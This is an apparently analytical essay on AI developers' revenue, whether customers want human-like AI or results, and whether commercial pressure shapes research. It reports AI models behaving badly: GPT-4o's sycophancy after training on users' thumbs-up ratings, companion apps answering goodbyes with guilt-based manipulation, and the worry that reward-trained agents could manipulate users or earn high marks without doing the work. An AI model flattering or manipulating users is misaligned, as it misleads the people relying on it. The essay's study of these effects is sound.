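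Studies of whole workforces have found smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI to official records and found that chatbots had essentially no effect on earnings or hours through 2024. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States had not changed unusually since ChatGPT appeared. Both results predate most of the growth in AI agents, and an average across all workers can hide losses confined to people in their first job.

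Suppose a law firm gives Claude to its senior lawyers, who use it for research they used to give trainees, and the firm then hires four trainees a year instead of six. It has replaced two trainees a year without laying anyone off. Anthropic's classifier could still count every conversation as augmentation, and the firm could truthfully tell Anthropic that each lawyer saves several hours a week. The Stanford results and the case studies could therefore both be right, and a developer could profit from replacing workers without selling a product that works without human help.

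### Present revenue and expected revenue

The evidence suggests that most customers now pay for help with work that people still direct and check, and that businesses automate many narrow tasks within that work. Individuals use Claude about equally for help and for automation. Agents usually fail when given whole projects, so such projects probably supply little of today's revenue, although customers also pay for failed attempts. For now, an AI developer can grow very fast without selling a system that fully replaces a worker.

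It is less clear that revenue from assistance can grow as fast as investors expect. If employers paid Accenture's standard rate of $348 a year for each of a billion people, developers would share $348 billion a year. PitchBook estimates that Anthropic alone would need at least about that much revenue in 2030 to justify its earlier valuation. According to Cabot Wealth, nearly $450 billion of Anthropic's purchase commitments fall due by the end of that year. Anthropic would have to earn far more from each worker, as it presumably does from programmers, or sell AI that does more of the work itself. A developer could earn most of its money from assistance today and still direct its research towards autonomy because it expects autonomy to bring in more revenue.

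Usage data can't show those expectations. Test scores can't either, because a model that fails 84% of freelance projects may be a disappointing product but a very promising research result.

Anthropic could fairly easily settle the question about present revenue. It already sorts conversations by type and bills its customers, so it could publish the share of each product's revenue that comes from automated and collaborative use, including sales through other companies' clouds. Splitting revenue between Claude Code, Cowork, chatbot subscriptions and metered access would help, but it wouldn't be enough, because a programmer can use Claude Code as an assistant or leave it to work overnight. An outside auditor would need to check the classifier, and a sample of large customers would need to report whether they have changed their hiring and whether a person reviews the results. The most useful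 document on expected revenue would be the internal forecast for each product that executives consult when they allocate computing power.

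## Do buyers want a human-like mind or only results?

An insurer that uses Claude to summarize its claims pays for accurate summaries and doesn't care whether the model reaches them the way an adjuster would. Other customers do pay for products that seem human, and developers train chatbots to be pleasant as well as correct. But a product can have a human manner, with a voice, a personality and a memory of earlier conversations, without thinking like a human. Claims that human-like AI sells are often based only on evidence about manner.

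### Products where resemblance sells

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI are popular but are a small business. Appetizer Mobile's *AI companion apps bring in 120m in 2025* (2025) cites an estimate by the research firm Appfigures that these apps earned $82 million on phones in the first half of 2025 and would pass $120 million by December. The full-year figure is about 1% of OpenAI's revenue for 2025. The estimate covers only the two main app stores, so it leaves out payments made on websites. By July people had downloaded the apps 220 million times, and most of them evidently paid nothing.

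Some people who pay for AI companions spend a good deal. Lin Jing, a student in Wuhan, told the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times that she had spent several hundred yuan (100 yuan is about $15) on monthly subscriptions to unlock more advanced conversations with an AI companion (*New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions*). She had previously spent money on romance games and saw the companion as a better version of them. A 16-year-old in the same article chatted with a free service when he was bored or had a problem, and stopped when the features he liked disappeared.

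For customers like Lin, the personality is the product. When Replika's maker removed erotic role-play in February 2023, many users complained that their companion had turned into a stranger, and the company soon restored the feature for existing customers. Something similar happened to OpenAI in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o, a model many people found warm, with the more capable GPT-5. After protests it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. But when OpenAI finally withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. (Only paying customers could choose it by then, so the share among them was higher, perhaps one or two in a hundred.)

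Synthetic voices are probably a larger business than AI companions. ElevenLabs, which sells them for audiobooks, dubbing and telephone agents, said it ended 2025 with annualised revenue above $330 million. An audiobook publisher wants a voice that sounds like a person who understands the story, but has no use for a machine that can get bored.

Products often offer both a human-like manner and useful results. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026) describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher who asks her smart speaker every morning about the weather and what to wear, then thanks it for the answer. A less friendly speaker would give the same forecast, but she might not have kept talking to it for two years.

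### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how this happened. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them more than it should "sycophancy".

OpenAI finishes training its chatbots with reinforcement learning, combining several reward signals that cover things like whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

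Giving approval more weight in a model's reward can lead training to push the model towards flattery, even if accuracy still counts. Suppose, as an invented example, that a frank answer scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for a fifth of the total reward and accuracy for the rest, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If each counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65.

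The model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it in advance liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the model.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

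OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the update is a reason to doubt that it set out to sell flattery, as are its published guidelines for model behaviour, which already discouraged it. But button presses and trial users' reactions measure customer satisfaction, so commercial feedback made the model more flattering without any executive asking for that. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks training on thumbs-up data at all is risky.

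### What people prefer in experiments

The trial users' reaction has also appeared in experiments. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where most readers of an online forum had judged them in the wrong, then read an AI's reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Each participant got either a reply that took their side or one that didn't.

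People rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live chats, they were also 13% more inclined to use the model again for similar questions, and they trusted it more. They became more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who had used the critical version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had used the flattering one.

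The same experiments also tested in two ways whether seeming human makes a reply more appealing. For 804 participants, the researchers varied the reply's style as well as its content, so some read a warm, informal message and others a neutral, machine-like one. On its own, the human-like style had no significant effect on how people rated the reply or whether they would come back. For another 801, the researchers kept the text the same but told some participants that a person had written it. Those participants trusted the reply more, rated it higher and were more inclined to return. People seem to value having an actual person on their side more than a human-like tone, and a developer cannot honestly offer them that person.

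But the critical version openly disapproved of what people had done, so these results partly show that people prefer approval to disapproval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) instead used a neutral chatbot for comparison, and some participants talked to the systems over several weeks. People still enjoyed the flattery, but those who received it became less satisfied with their offline social lives. Steve Rathje and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied 3,285 people discussing political topics with four models. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, they concluded that people prefer flattering AI and fail to notice the flattery, though other scientists had not yet reviewed the work.

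A model that flatters more than usual may not sell better. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one OpenAI model four sets of instructions and randomly assigned each person to one of them. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with it, and in another, 198 people used it to improve an email.

| Instructions to the model | Accuracy when a user pushed back | Users' ratings compared with the ordinary model |
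|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | Less respectful, satisfying and trustworthy |
| None (the ordinary model) | 59.6% | – |
| Agree strongly | 8.7% | No significant difference |

The fourth version, which was less flattering, also did no better than the ordinary model. With only about 50 people per version in each study, the researchers could have missed a small difference. But the ordinary model already agreed with users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time on one test, so it may have been flattering enough for most users. The finished emails did not differ significantly in quality, so users of the accurate version gave it lower ratings for equally useful help. A developer that ranks models by user ratings would therefore have a reason to reject the accurate version, even if the developer charges for work.

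Ratings don't measure sales, though. A free chatbot can please someone by consoling them after a quarrel, but a company that pays for working software will soon find out whether it works.

### Whether an AI should seem like someone

Mustafa Suleyman, whose team at Microsoft wants to build a limited kind of superintelligence, has argued against making AI more like a person. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (Suleyman, August 2025), he warned of "seemingly conscious AI", meaning systems that show the outward signs of consciousness whether or not they are conscious. He thought developers could build one within a few years by combining fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory and claims of inner experience. Companion apps already sell the first three of these features.

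Suleyman expects many people to believe so firmly in the illusion of conscious AI that they campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. *Seemingly conscious AI is coming* (Suleyman, 2025), a newspaper version of the essay, calls debates about whether AI can be conscious a distraction, because the illusion is harmful either way. He wants systems that present themselves only as AI and never claim feelings such as shame or jealousy. In a passage that Willison quotes, he asks for AI that "maximizes utility while minimizing markers of consciousness."

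But TechRadar's *AI that seems conscious is coming* also quotes him as wanting AI to fulfil its potential as a "helpful companion", and a companion that remembers its owner's troubles and answers kindly will seem conscious to some people whatever it says about itself. Another objection is that nobody knows how to test a machine for consciousness, and training models never to mention feelings destroys some of the little evidence there might be. Larissa Schiavo of Eleos, a group that studies the welfare of AI systems, replied that people can worry about both deluded users and the models.

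Some evidence suggests that AI companions help. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues found that talking to one reduced loneliness, at least for a while, about as much as talking to another person and more than watching videos. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 said without being asked that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. One Reddit user in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) credited ChatGPT's validation with real improvements in mental health. These are people's own reports, and the survey had no comparison group. Still, a rule that keeps machines from being good company does little for people who have nobody to talk to.

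Longer studies are less encouraging. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues in which the kind of chatbot assigned made no significant difference, but people who chose to use it more were lonelier and more dependent on it. This may be because lonely people use chatbots more. The commercial incentive is clearer. De Freitas and colleagues also found that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with an emotionally manipulative message, such as an appeal to guilt, and that these messages could lead to up to 14 times as much chatting afterwards.

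China in effect regulates AI that people use for company separately from AI that they use for results. Five government bodies published rules in April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and the rules came into force on 15 July. They cover services that simulate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to provide continuous emotional interaction. Hunton's *China's First Regulatory Framework for Virtual Companions Soon to Take Effect* explains that they exempt customer service, work assistants, education and research tools that involve no such interaction.

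China's rules say providers may not aim to replace users' social contacts or produce content that panders excessively to users, according to 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). Providers must also issue a reminder to anyone who has used a service for more than two hours without a break, Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports. Global Times adds that they may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada yeni tehlike* puts the maximum fine at only 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, but regulators can also close a service.

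Xinhua reports that three large services, ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao, suspended the features that let people create characters. The three companies make most of their money elsewhere. They evidently thought virtual lovers were not worth the trouble, but kept selling AI for work.

### What predicting human text teaches a model

A chatbot's friendly manner comes mostly from the last stages of training. In the first and usually largest stage, a model learns to predict text that people wrote. It reads a passage one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. The developer adjusts the model to reduce its average loss:

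L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, T for the number of tokens in the text and x_t for the token that actually came next. The sum runs over all T tokens. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, the loss for that token is about 0.11, and if the probability was only 0.1, the loss is 2.3.

The formula doesn't depend on whether the text is true. If people often write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model reduces its loss by predicting that they will. So a model trained this way would seem limited to the knowledge of the people it copies.

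A model trained on people's answers can be right more often than any one of them, because people make different mistakes. Suppose three experts answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right 78.4% of the time, which is the chance that all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). A model that imitates one of the three at random is right 70% of the time. A model that learns from all three and gives their most common answer is right 78.4% of the time, because it avoids mistakes that only one expert makes.

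Edwin Zhang and colleagues showed this with chess in 2024. They trained a model only on games by players rated 1,000 or lower, roughly casual club level. The model played at about 1,500 when it chose its most probable move instead of picking at random among the likely ones. The gain has limits, because if the three experts share a misleading textbook, they will all make the same mistakes. And if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. In Zhang and colleagues' work, a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not improve this way because their games were too alike.

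Eliezer Yudkowsky has pointed out that predicting text can also be harder than writing it. A chemist may need a month in the laboratory to get one number in a table of results, but a model has to predict that number from the preceding paragraphs. Predicting it well would take more knowledge of chemistry than writing the paragraph does. The training loss therefore rewards knowledge of the world as well as imitation of the people who describe it, but it never rewards a better answer than the one in the text.

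### Rewards with no human example

Reinforcement learning can reward a better answer. Developers give the model a task x, let it write an answer y, and score the answer with a reward r. They then adjust the model to increase

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward over many tasks and answers. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, where KL measures the drift and β sets the weight of the penalty. Some developers set β to zero. If the task is to write a program, r can be 1 when the program passes its tests and 0 when it doesn't, so a strange program and an elegant one get the same reward if both pass.

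The choice of reward, r, determines what kind of system results. If r comes from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the formula describes what went wrong with GPT-4o, where training rewarded flattery. Training doesn't reward flattery if r comes from a test whose score flattery can't change.

Buyers who want results can be better off with a system that resembles people less. An early example is AlphaGo Zero, a go program that DeepMind trained in 2017 entirely on games against itself. DeepMind compared it with a version that had learned from human experts' games. That version was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day.

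Language models have shown a similar trade-off. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, published in January 2025, with rewards for correct answers and no human examples of reasoning. Its score on a hard American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to more than 70%, but its reasoning mixed languages and was difficult to read. For R1, the version it offered to the public, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning, apparently because customers wanted to be able to follow the answers as well as get them.

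David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made this into a general argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They write that human text is running out as a source of progress in mathematics, programming and science, because the best text is already in the training data and no text can contain discoveries that nobody has made. They want agents to learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measurements such as a material's strength or a user's heart rate, instead of a person's opinion of whether an action looks promising. They also doubt that agents should reason as people do. An agent that copied human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one that did so 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics.

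Silver and Sutton give DeepMind's AlphaProof as an example. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more, which software could check. Many kinds of work can't be checked this way. A company may wait years to learn whether a strategy was good, and can't try it a million times. Silver and Sutton suggest that users could supply the feedback instead, for example by saying whether a cake tasted good. The researcher Steven Byrnes objected that an agent with such a reward might learn to manipulate the user instead of baking a better cake, which is the GPT-4o problem with a more capable model. Silver has since left DeepMind to found a company based on these ideas, so he now has a financial interest in the argument.

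It is unclear how far current models have moved beyond human methods. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that, given enough attempts at each problem, the original models solved at least as many problems as versions trained further with reinforcement learning. The training had mostly made good answers more frequent, without adding new ones. The models they tested were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the finding may not hold for systems that have since solved problems no mathematician had solved.

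### Modelling human thought itself

Research that aims at human-like thought looks quite different. In a study published in Nature in July 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices, and wrote it out as text. They then trained Llama, an open model from Meta, to predict each person's next choice, and called the result Centaur. They used the same loss as for ordinary text, but counted it only on the people's choices, including their mistakes.

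Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological theories did in nearly every experiment. Its average loss was about 0.44, against 0.56 for the theories, which is roughly equivalent to giving a person's actual choice a probability of 64% rather than 57%. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task, for example by replacing spaceships with flying carpets. Its internal activity also became better at predicting people's brain scans, although it had not trained on any.

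Critics doubt that Centaur is a model of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, reported that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven, and that it gave reaction times of a millisecond. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to pick a particular option. A person would obey, but Centaur often kept predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions, which suggests that it had learned patterns in the answers without understanding the task. Centaur could still help researchers plan experiments, since a forecast can be accurate without explaining behavior, but it is weak evidence that anyone has reproduced human cognition.

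It doesn't seem to interest many buyers either. Binz and Schulz work at Helmholtz Munich, a publicly funded research centre, and made the model freely available. A few of their co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, but no large developer is known to sell a product based on it. The closest commercial work is in market research, where clients want to know what people would choose, even when they would choose badly. Researchers led by Joon Sung Park at Stanford interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Park went on to co-found Simile, which raised $100 million in February 2026 to simulate customers for companies, a large sum for a start-up but about what OpenAI takes in every day.

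### Which products reward which kind of AI

| What the customer buys | What earns the money | Training that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| A companion or a narrator's voice | Human-like manner | Human examples and users' ratings |
| Drafts, summaries and customer support | Output as good as a competent employee's | Human text, then ratings by experts |
| Working software, proofs and chip designs | Results that pass a test, by any method | Reinforcement learning on checkable results |
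| Simulated customers | Accurate copies of human choices, errors included | Records of what people chose |

Much office work belongs in the second row because other people have to use it. For example, a contract has to follow the conventions that lawyers and judges expect, and a clever new form of contract could fail in court. A buyer can judge the contract by these human standards without knowing how the model produced it.

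Customers in the third row gain most when a system departs from human methods, provided they can check its results. In May 2025 DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and tests programs, had found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres. It recovered on average 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide, which is worth a great deal of money at Google's size. DeepMind also considered it an advantage that engineers could read the code, so even here the customer wanted something a person could understand.

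Only buyers of simulated customers clearly pay for closer imitation of human thought, and that market is small. Users of companion apps pay for the appearance of a mind, and buyers in the larger markets pay for work. A developer can serve several of these markets with one model by adding a warm personality late in training or through instructions. But users' approval then becomes part of the feedback on a model that other customers rely on for accuracy. A lawyer who asks whether a clause is safe needs to know if it isn't, but the model may have learned from millions of ratings that people prefer agreement.

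## Does revenue change what developers research?

The flattery in GPT-4o shows that customers can change how a model behaves. It is harder to establish whether they also change what researchers work on. The best evidence would be a developer that changed its research after its sources of revenue changed, with no obvious scientific reason to do so. There are many examples of profitable research that a curious scientist might have chosen anyway, but they are much weaker evidence.

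### A test built from payrolls

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from wage statistics. OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each. An occupation counted as mostly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital. People in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Ranking by total wages favours common jobs. In a hypothetical example, a million clerks earning $50,000 each ($50 billion) would far outrank 10,000 astronomers earning $130,000 each ($1.3 billion).

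Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of these, other experts compared unlabelled work by models and by professionals. In the first results OpenAI published, a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, came top, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the professional's or better. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April. Those are the company's own figures, and the experts in the original study agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so a gap of a point or two means little.

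The test revealed formatting errors that engineers could fix. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs had contained black squares, which disappeared after Patwardhan and colleagues instructed the model to check its files as images before submitting them. The share of slide decks with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. These errors matter to customers, but fixing them teaches researchers little about intelligence. Still, writing new instructions is a much smaller change than starting a new research programme.

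A test can also favour one kind of product over another. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers steer AI towards replacing people when they compare the scores of an AI working alone and a person working alone. GDPval makes this kind of comparison. It gives the model the full context at the start and takes one answer, so a model gains nothing from asking a good question, although OpenAI found that scores fell when the request contained less context. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study in which improving a model's own accuracy could worsen the joint performance of the model and a person, because people could not predict when the more complex model would be wrong.

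Some researchers would keep solo tests, which run an AI system without a user, for cheap screening. They would use simulated users for quick experiments and test with real people before release. They concede that solo tests dominate partly because recruiting people is slow and expensive. But researchers also relied on solo tests when they were building chess programs that nobody bought, so revenue can't fully explain the practice.

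OpenAI also funded FrontierMath, a test whose problems interest mathematicians but almost no customers. Tests therefore provide moderate evidence that revenue changes what developers research. OpenAI used wages to choose what went into GDPval, but outsiders don't know how much training effort it has devoted to raising the score.

### The market for practice work

Developers buy much of the material for reinforcement learning from other companies. Surge AI, Scale AI and Mercor recruit professionals to write tasks, reference answers and marking schemes. Mechanize and other start-ups build training environments. An environment might be a copy of an expenses system containing 40 invoices, two of them duplicates. After the agent processes the invoices, a program checks the records and gives a reward only if the agent paid the 38 genuine ones and refused the duplicates.

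Nobody publishes reliable totals for this market. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. It also reported that OpenAI expected to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030. That $1 billion would be about 5% of OpenAI's research and development costs for 2025. Surge AI reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024. Mercor, which investors valued at $10 billion in October 2025, said it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day.

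An AI company's orders for training data can reveal what it is training its models to do. In June 2025, when Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data supplier Scale AI, OpenAI wound down its work with Scale and Google reportedly planned to do the same. Both had reason to worry about a competitor owning nearly half of a supplier that knew their plans.

Developers start with work that is easy to score because training requires so many attempts. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at a set of tasks. If a program checks each attempt for one cent, scoring costs $100. If an expert paid $100 an hour spends an hour on each, roughly the time graders needed for a GDPval comparison, scoring costs $1 million. This favours software, where tests are cheap, regardless of demand for the result.

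Developers can reduce the cost by having an expert write a marking scheme once, which another model then applies to every attempt. This makes it possible to train on legal memos or business plans, although the model may learn to get high marks without doing the work well. Developers must still decide which professions are worth the expert's fee. A thousand tasks at $1,000 each cost $1 million whether they train a model to value companies or to catalogue medieval manuscripts, but only company valuation has many rich buyers.

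OpenAI's hiring shows this effect. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the company had hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at $150 an hour, to write prompts and build financial models. The hires fit the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI now sells to banks. Technical convenience and scientific interest explain them less well, because banking work is hard to score and no theory of intelligence gives special importance to company buyouts.

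This is the strongest evidence that expected revenue affects what developers train their models to do, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. Developers also hire mathematicians, physicists and doctors to write tasks. Without knowing how much they spend on each profession, we can't tell whether the bankers were a priority or just one of many groups they hired.

### Who gets the computing power

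OpenAI apparently used most of its computing for research in 2024, despite pressure to sell. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $7 billion on computing that year, including roughly $5 billion on research and $2 billion on serving users. Most of the research computing went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training of its products.

The balance may have changed since then. Research and development made up about 56% of OpenAI's total costs in 2025, according to its accounts, but that includes researchers' pay as well as computers. Anthropic's computing bill for 2025 covers both training and running its models, according to the Los Angeles Times, so it doesn't show whether the balance has changed there.

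These figures show that serving customers has not crowded out research, but they don't show whether the research is meant to serve customers. A billion dollars spent on experiments would look the same in the accounts whether the experiments were about making agents cheaper or about how models learn.

Safety research gets a smaller share of computing power. Anthropic has said that about 6% of its research computing went to safety work in a sample week of July 2026. That week may not be typical, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety. The computing share also understates work done mostly by people, such as reading a model's transcripts for signs of deception. But Anthropic's founders have argued that safety research needs the most advanced models, which are expensive to run, so the share is still some indication of how much safety research the company does.

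In July 2023 OpenAI promised more, pledging 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Fortune later reported that OpenAI never kept the promise and repeatedly turned down the team's requests. The company broke up the team in May 2024. The two companies' percentages aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's pledge covered a fixed stock of computing power and Anthropic's figure covers one week of research. Neither is good evidence about the effect of revenue in particular, because a laboratory with no customers might also give safety a small share if it badly wanted to be first to superintelligence.

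### Code red

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on many tests. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He told them to concentrate on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, encouraged temporary transfers to the teams doing that work, and set up a daily call for those responsible. According to the Wall Street Journal, he also wanted OpenAI to pause side projects such as Sora for eight weeks and to make better use of signals from users, the kind of feedback that had led GPT-4o to flatter people.

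This is good evidence that competition for users can change what OpenAI's staff do within days. But Altman put ChatGPT's popularity, on which later revenue depended, ahead of immediate revenue. He also delayed advertising and shopping agents, which would have brought in money. Many of the people who moved were probably product engineers, and a few weeks on ChatGPT may not alter a research programme that takes years.

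Some researchers have said the longer-term programme left no room for them. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team with the 20% promise, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike went to Anthropic to continue similar work.

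Jerry Tworek, who had led much of OpenAI's work on reasoning models and co-wrote GDPval, left in January 2026, saying he wanted to explore kinds of research that were hard to do at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported the next month that OpenAI was putting ChatGPT ahead of long-term research and that senior staff had left as a result. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this, saying that foundational research, including hundreds of projects that researchers had proposed themselves, still took most of the company's computing and investment.

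Chen's reply fits Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 if "foundational" covers everything except serving users. It may cover less, and only OpenAI knows what it includes. Tworek's career also supports both sides. OpenAI backed his reasoning research before that work had any customers, and the company might never have found its most valuable method if sales alone had guided its research. After the method succeeded, he apparently found it harder to get support for something different.

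At Meta, Yann LeCun had argued for years that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. After Mark Zuckerberg reorganised the company's AI research around its new superintelligence unit, LeCun left at the end of 2025 to start a company that trains models to predict how the physical world behaves. He said Meta would partner with the new company, which suggests that Meta saw some value in his approach but preferred to use its own computing power for language models.

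People who leave tend to be those who lost an argument, so farewell posts mostly give one side of it. Some of the proposals that developers reject must also be bad. The departures are moderate evidence that large developers narrow their research once a method sells, but a laboratory with no revenue would also narrow its research if it were convinced it had found the right method.

### How industry came to lead the field

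Researchers who can't do their work at a large developer might once have returned to a university to do it, but for work on the largest models, that option had mostly disappeared before ChatGPT existed. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson report in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Science, 2023) that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies produced 11% of the largest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021, when their models were on average 29 times as large as those from universities.

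Stanford's AI Index, which uses a broader list of notable models, put industry's share at nearly 90% for 2024, up from 60% the year before. Universities still publish many of the most cited papers, and they can study the models that companies release, but they can seldom test whether a different kind of model would work at the same scale.

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined how researchers justified their work in 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. The most common justifications were performance, generalisation, efficiency and novelty. Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm. Over the decade, the share of papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24% to 55%.

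The study doesn't show that corporate money produced those values, since professors with no industry funding also get papers accepted by beating the previous best score. The two conferences have since asked authors to discuss the wider effects of their work, so the 1% figure is out of date. Ahmed and colleagues offer strong evidence that companies decide which large models exist, but the evidence that companies changed what other researchers consider worth doing is weaker.

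### AI that builds AI

An AI system that can do AI research is valuable to a developer even if no customer ever buys it. It does the work of some of the most expensive employees in the world, and its results go into the next model, which will do the same work better if the system works well enough. The mathematician I. J. Good described this prospect in 1965, and Anthropic has since included it in a business plan presented to investors.

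Mowshowitz calls this plan "closing the loop". Anthropic wrote that "each version of Claude is used to help build the next" and that the computing it devotes to internal use compounds the gains, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The company expects this to strengthen its lead.

Anthropic's business model gives it a good reason to keep improving its models. Amodei told Big Technology in 2025 that most of Anthropic's revenue came through its API, much of it from companies that built Claude into their own products. These companies can switch to a rival's model more easily than a person can give up a familiar app, so Anthropic's income depends heavily on how good its latest model is.

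According to Business Standard, Anthropic reported these measurements:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Contributions to Anthropic's code written by Claude, September 2026 | More than 90% |
| Code contributed per engineer per day, July–September 2026 | More than 45 times the 2024 average |
| Value of internal Claude use, at customers' prices | Passed monthly staff costs, excluding pay in shares, in April 2026 |
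| Growth in that value, January–September 2026 | More than 250-fold |

The volume of code is a poor measure of research, because an engineer who produces 45 times as much code has not had 45 times as many good ideas. The value of internal use is a better measure. Anthropic was so short of computing power in the third quarter that it rented more at short notice. If paying customers would have bought the capacity its staff used, Anthropic gave up sales worth more than its payroll to speed up its research. That is one of the few visible cases of a developer choosing research over immediate revenue, although Anthropic presumably expects better models to bring in more revenue later.

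Using ratings made by its own models, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI, which measures something slightly different, said in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, and more than half of the intern's successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human help.

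Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI dramatically speeds up progress. According to Enter.co's *Anthropic*, the company reaches it if the pace of improvement doubles from a baseline and AI is a plausible cause. Models would then improve as much in six months as they used to in a year. In the 2 November version of its prospectus, Anthropic warned that it might be about to meet this definition, basing the warning more on internal estimates and expectations of future models than on its current ones. It also admitted that it had once failed to notice or appreciate a significant acceleration until afterwards.

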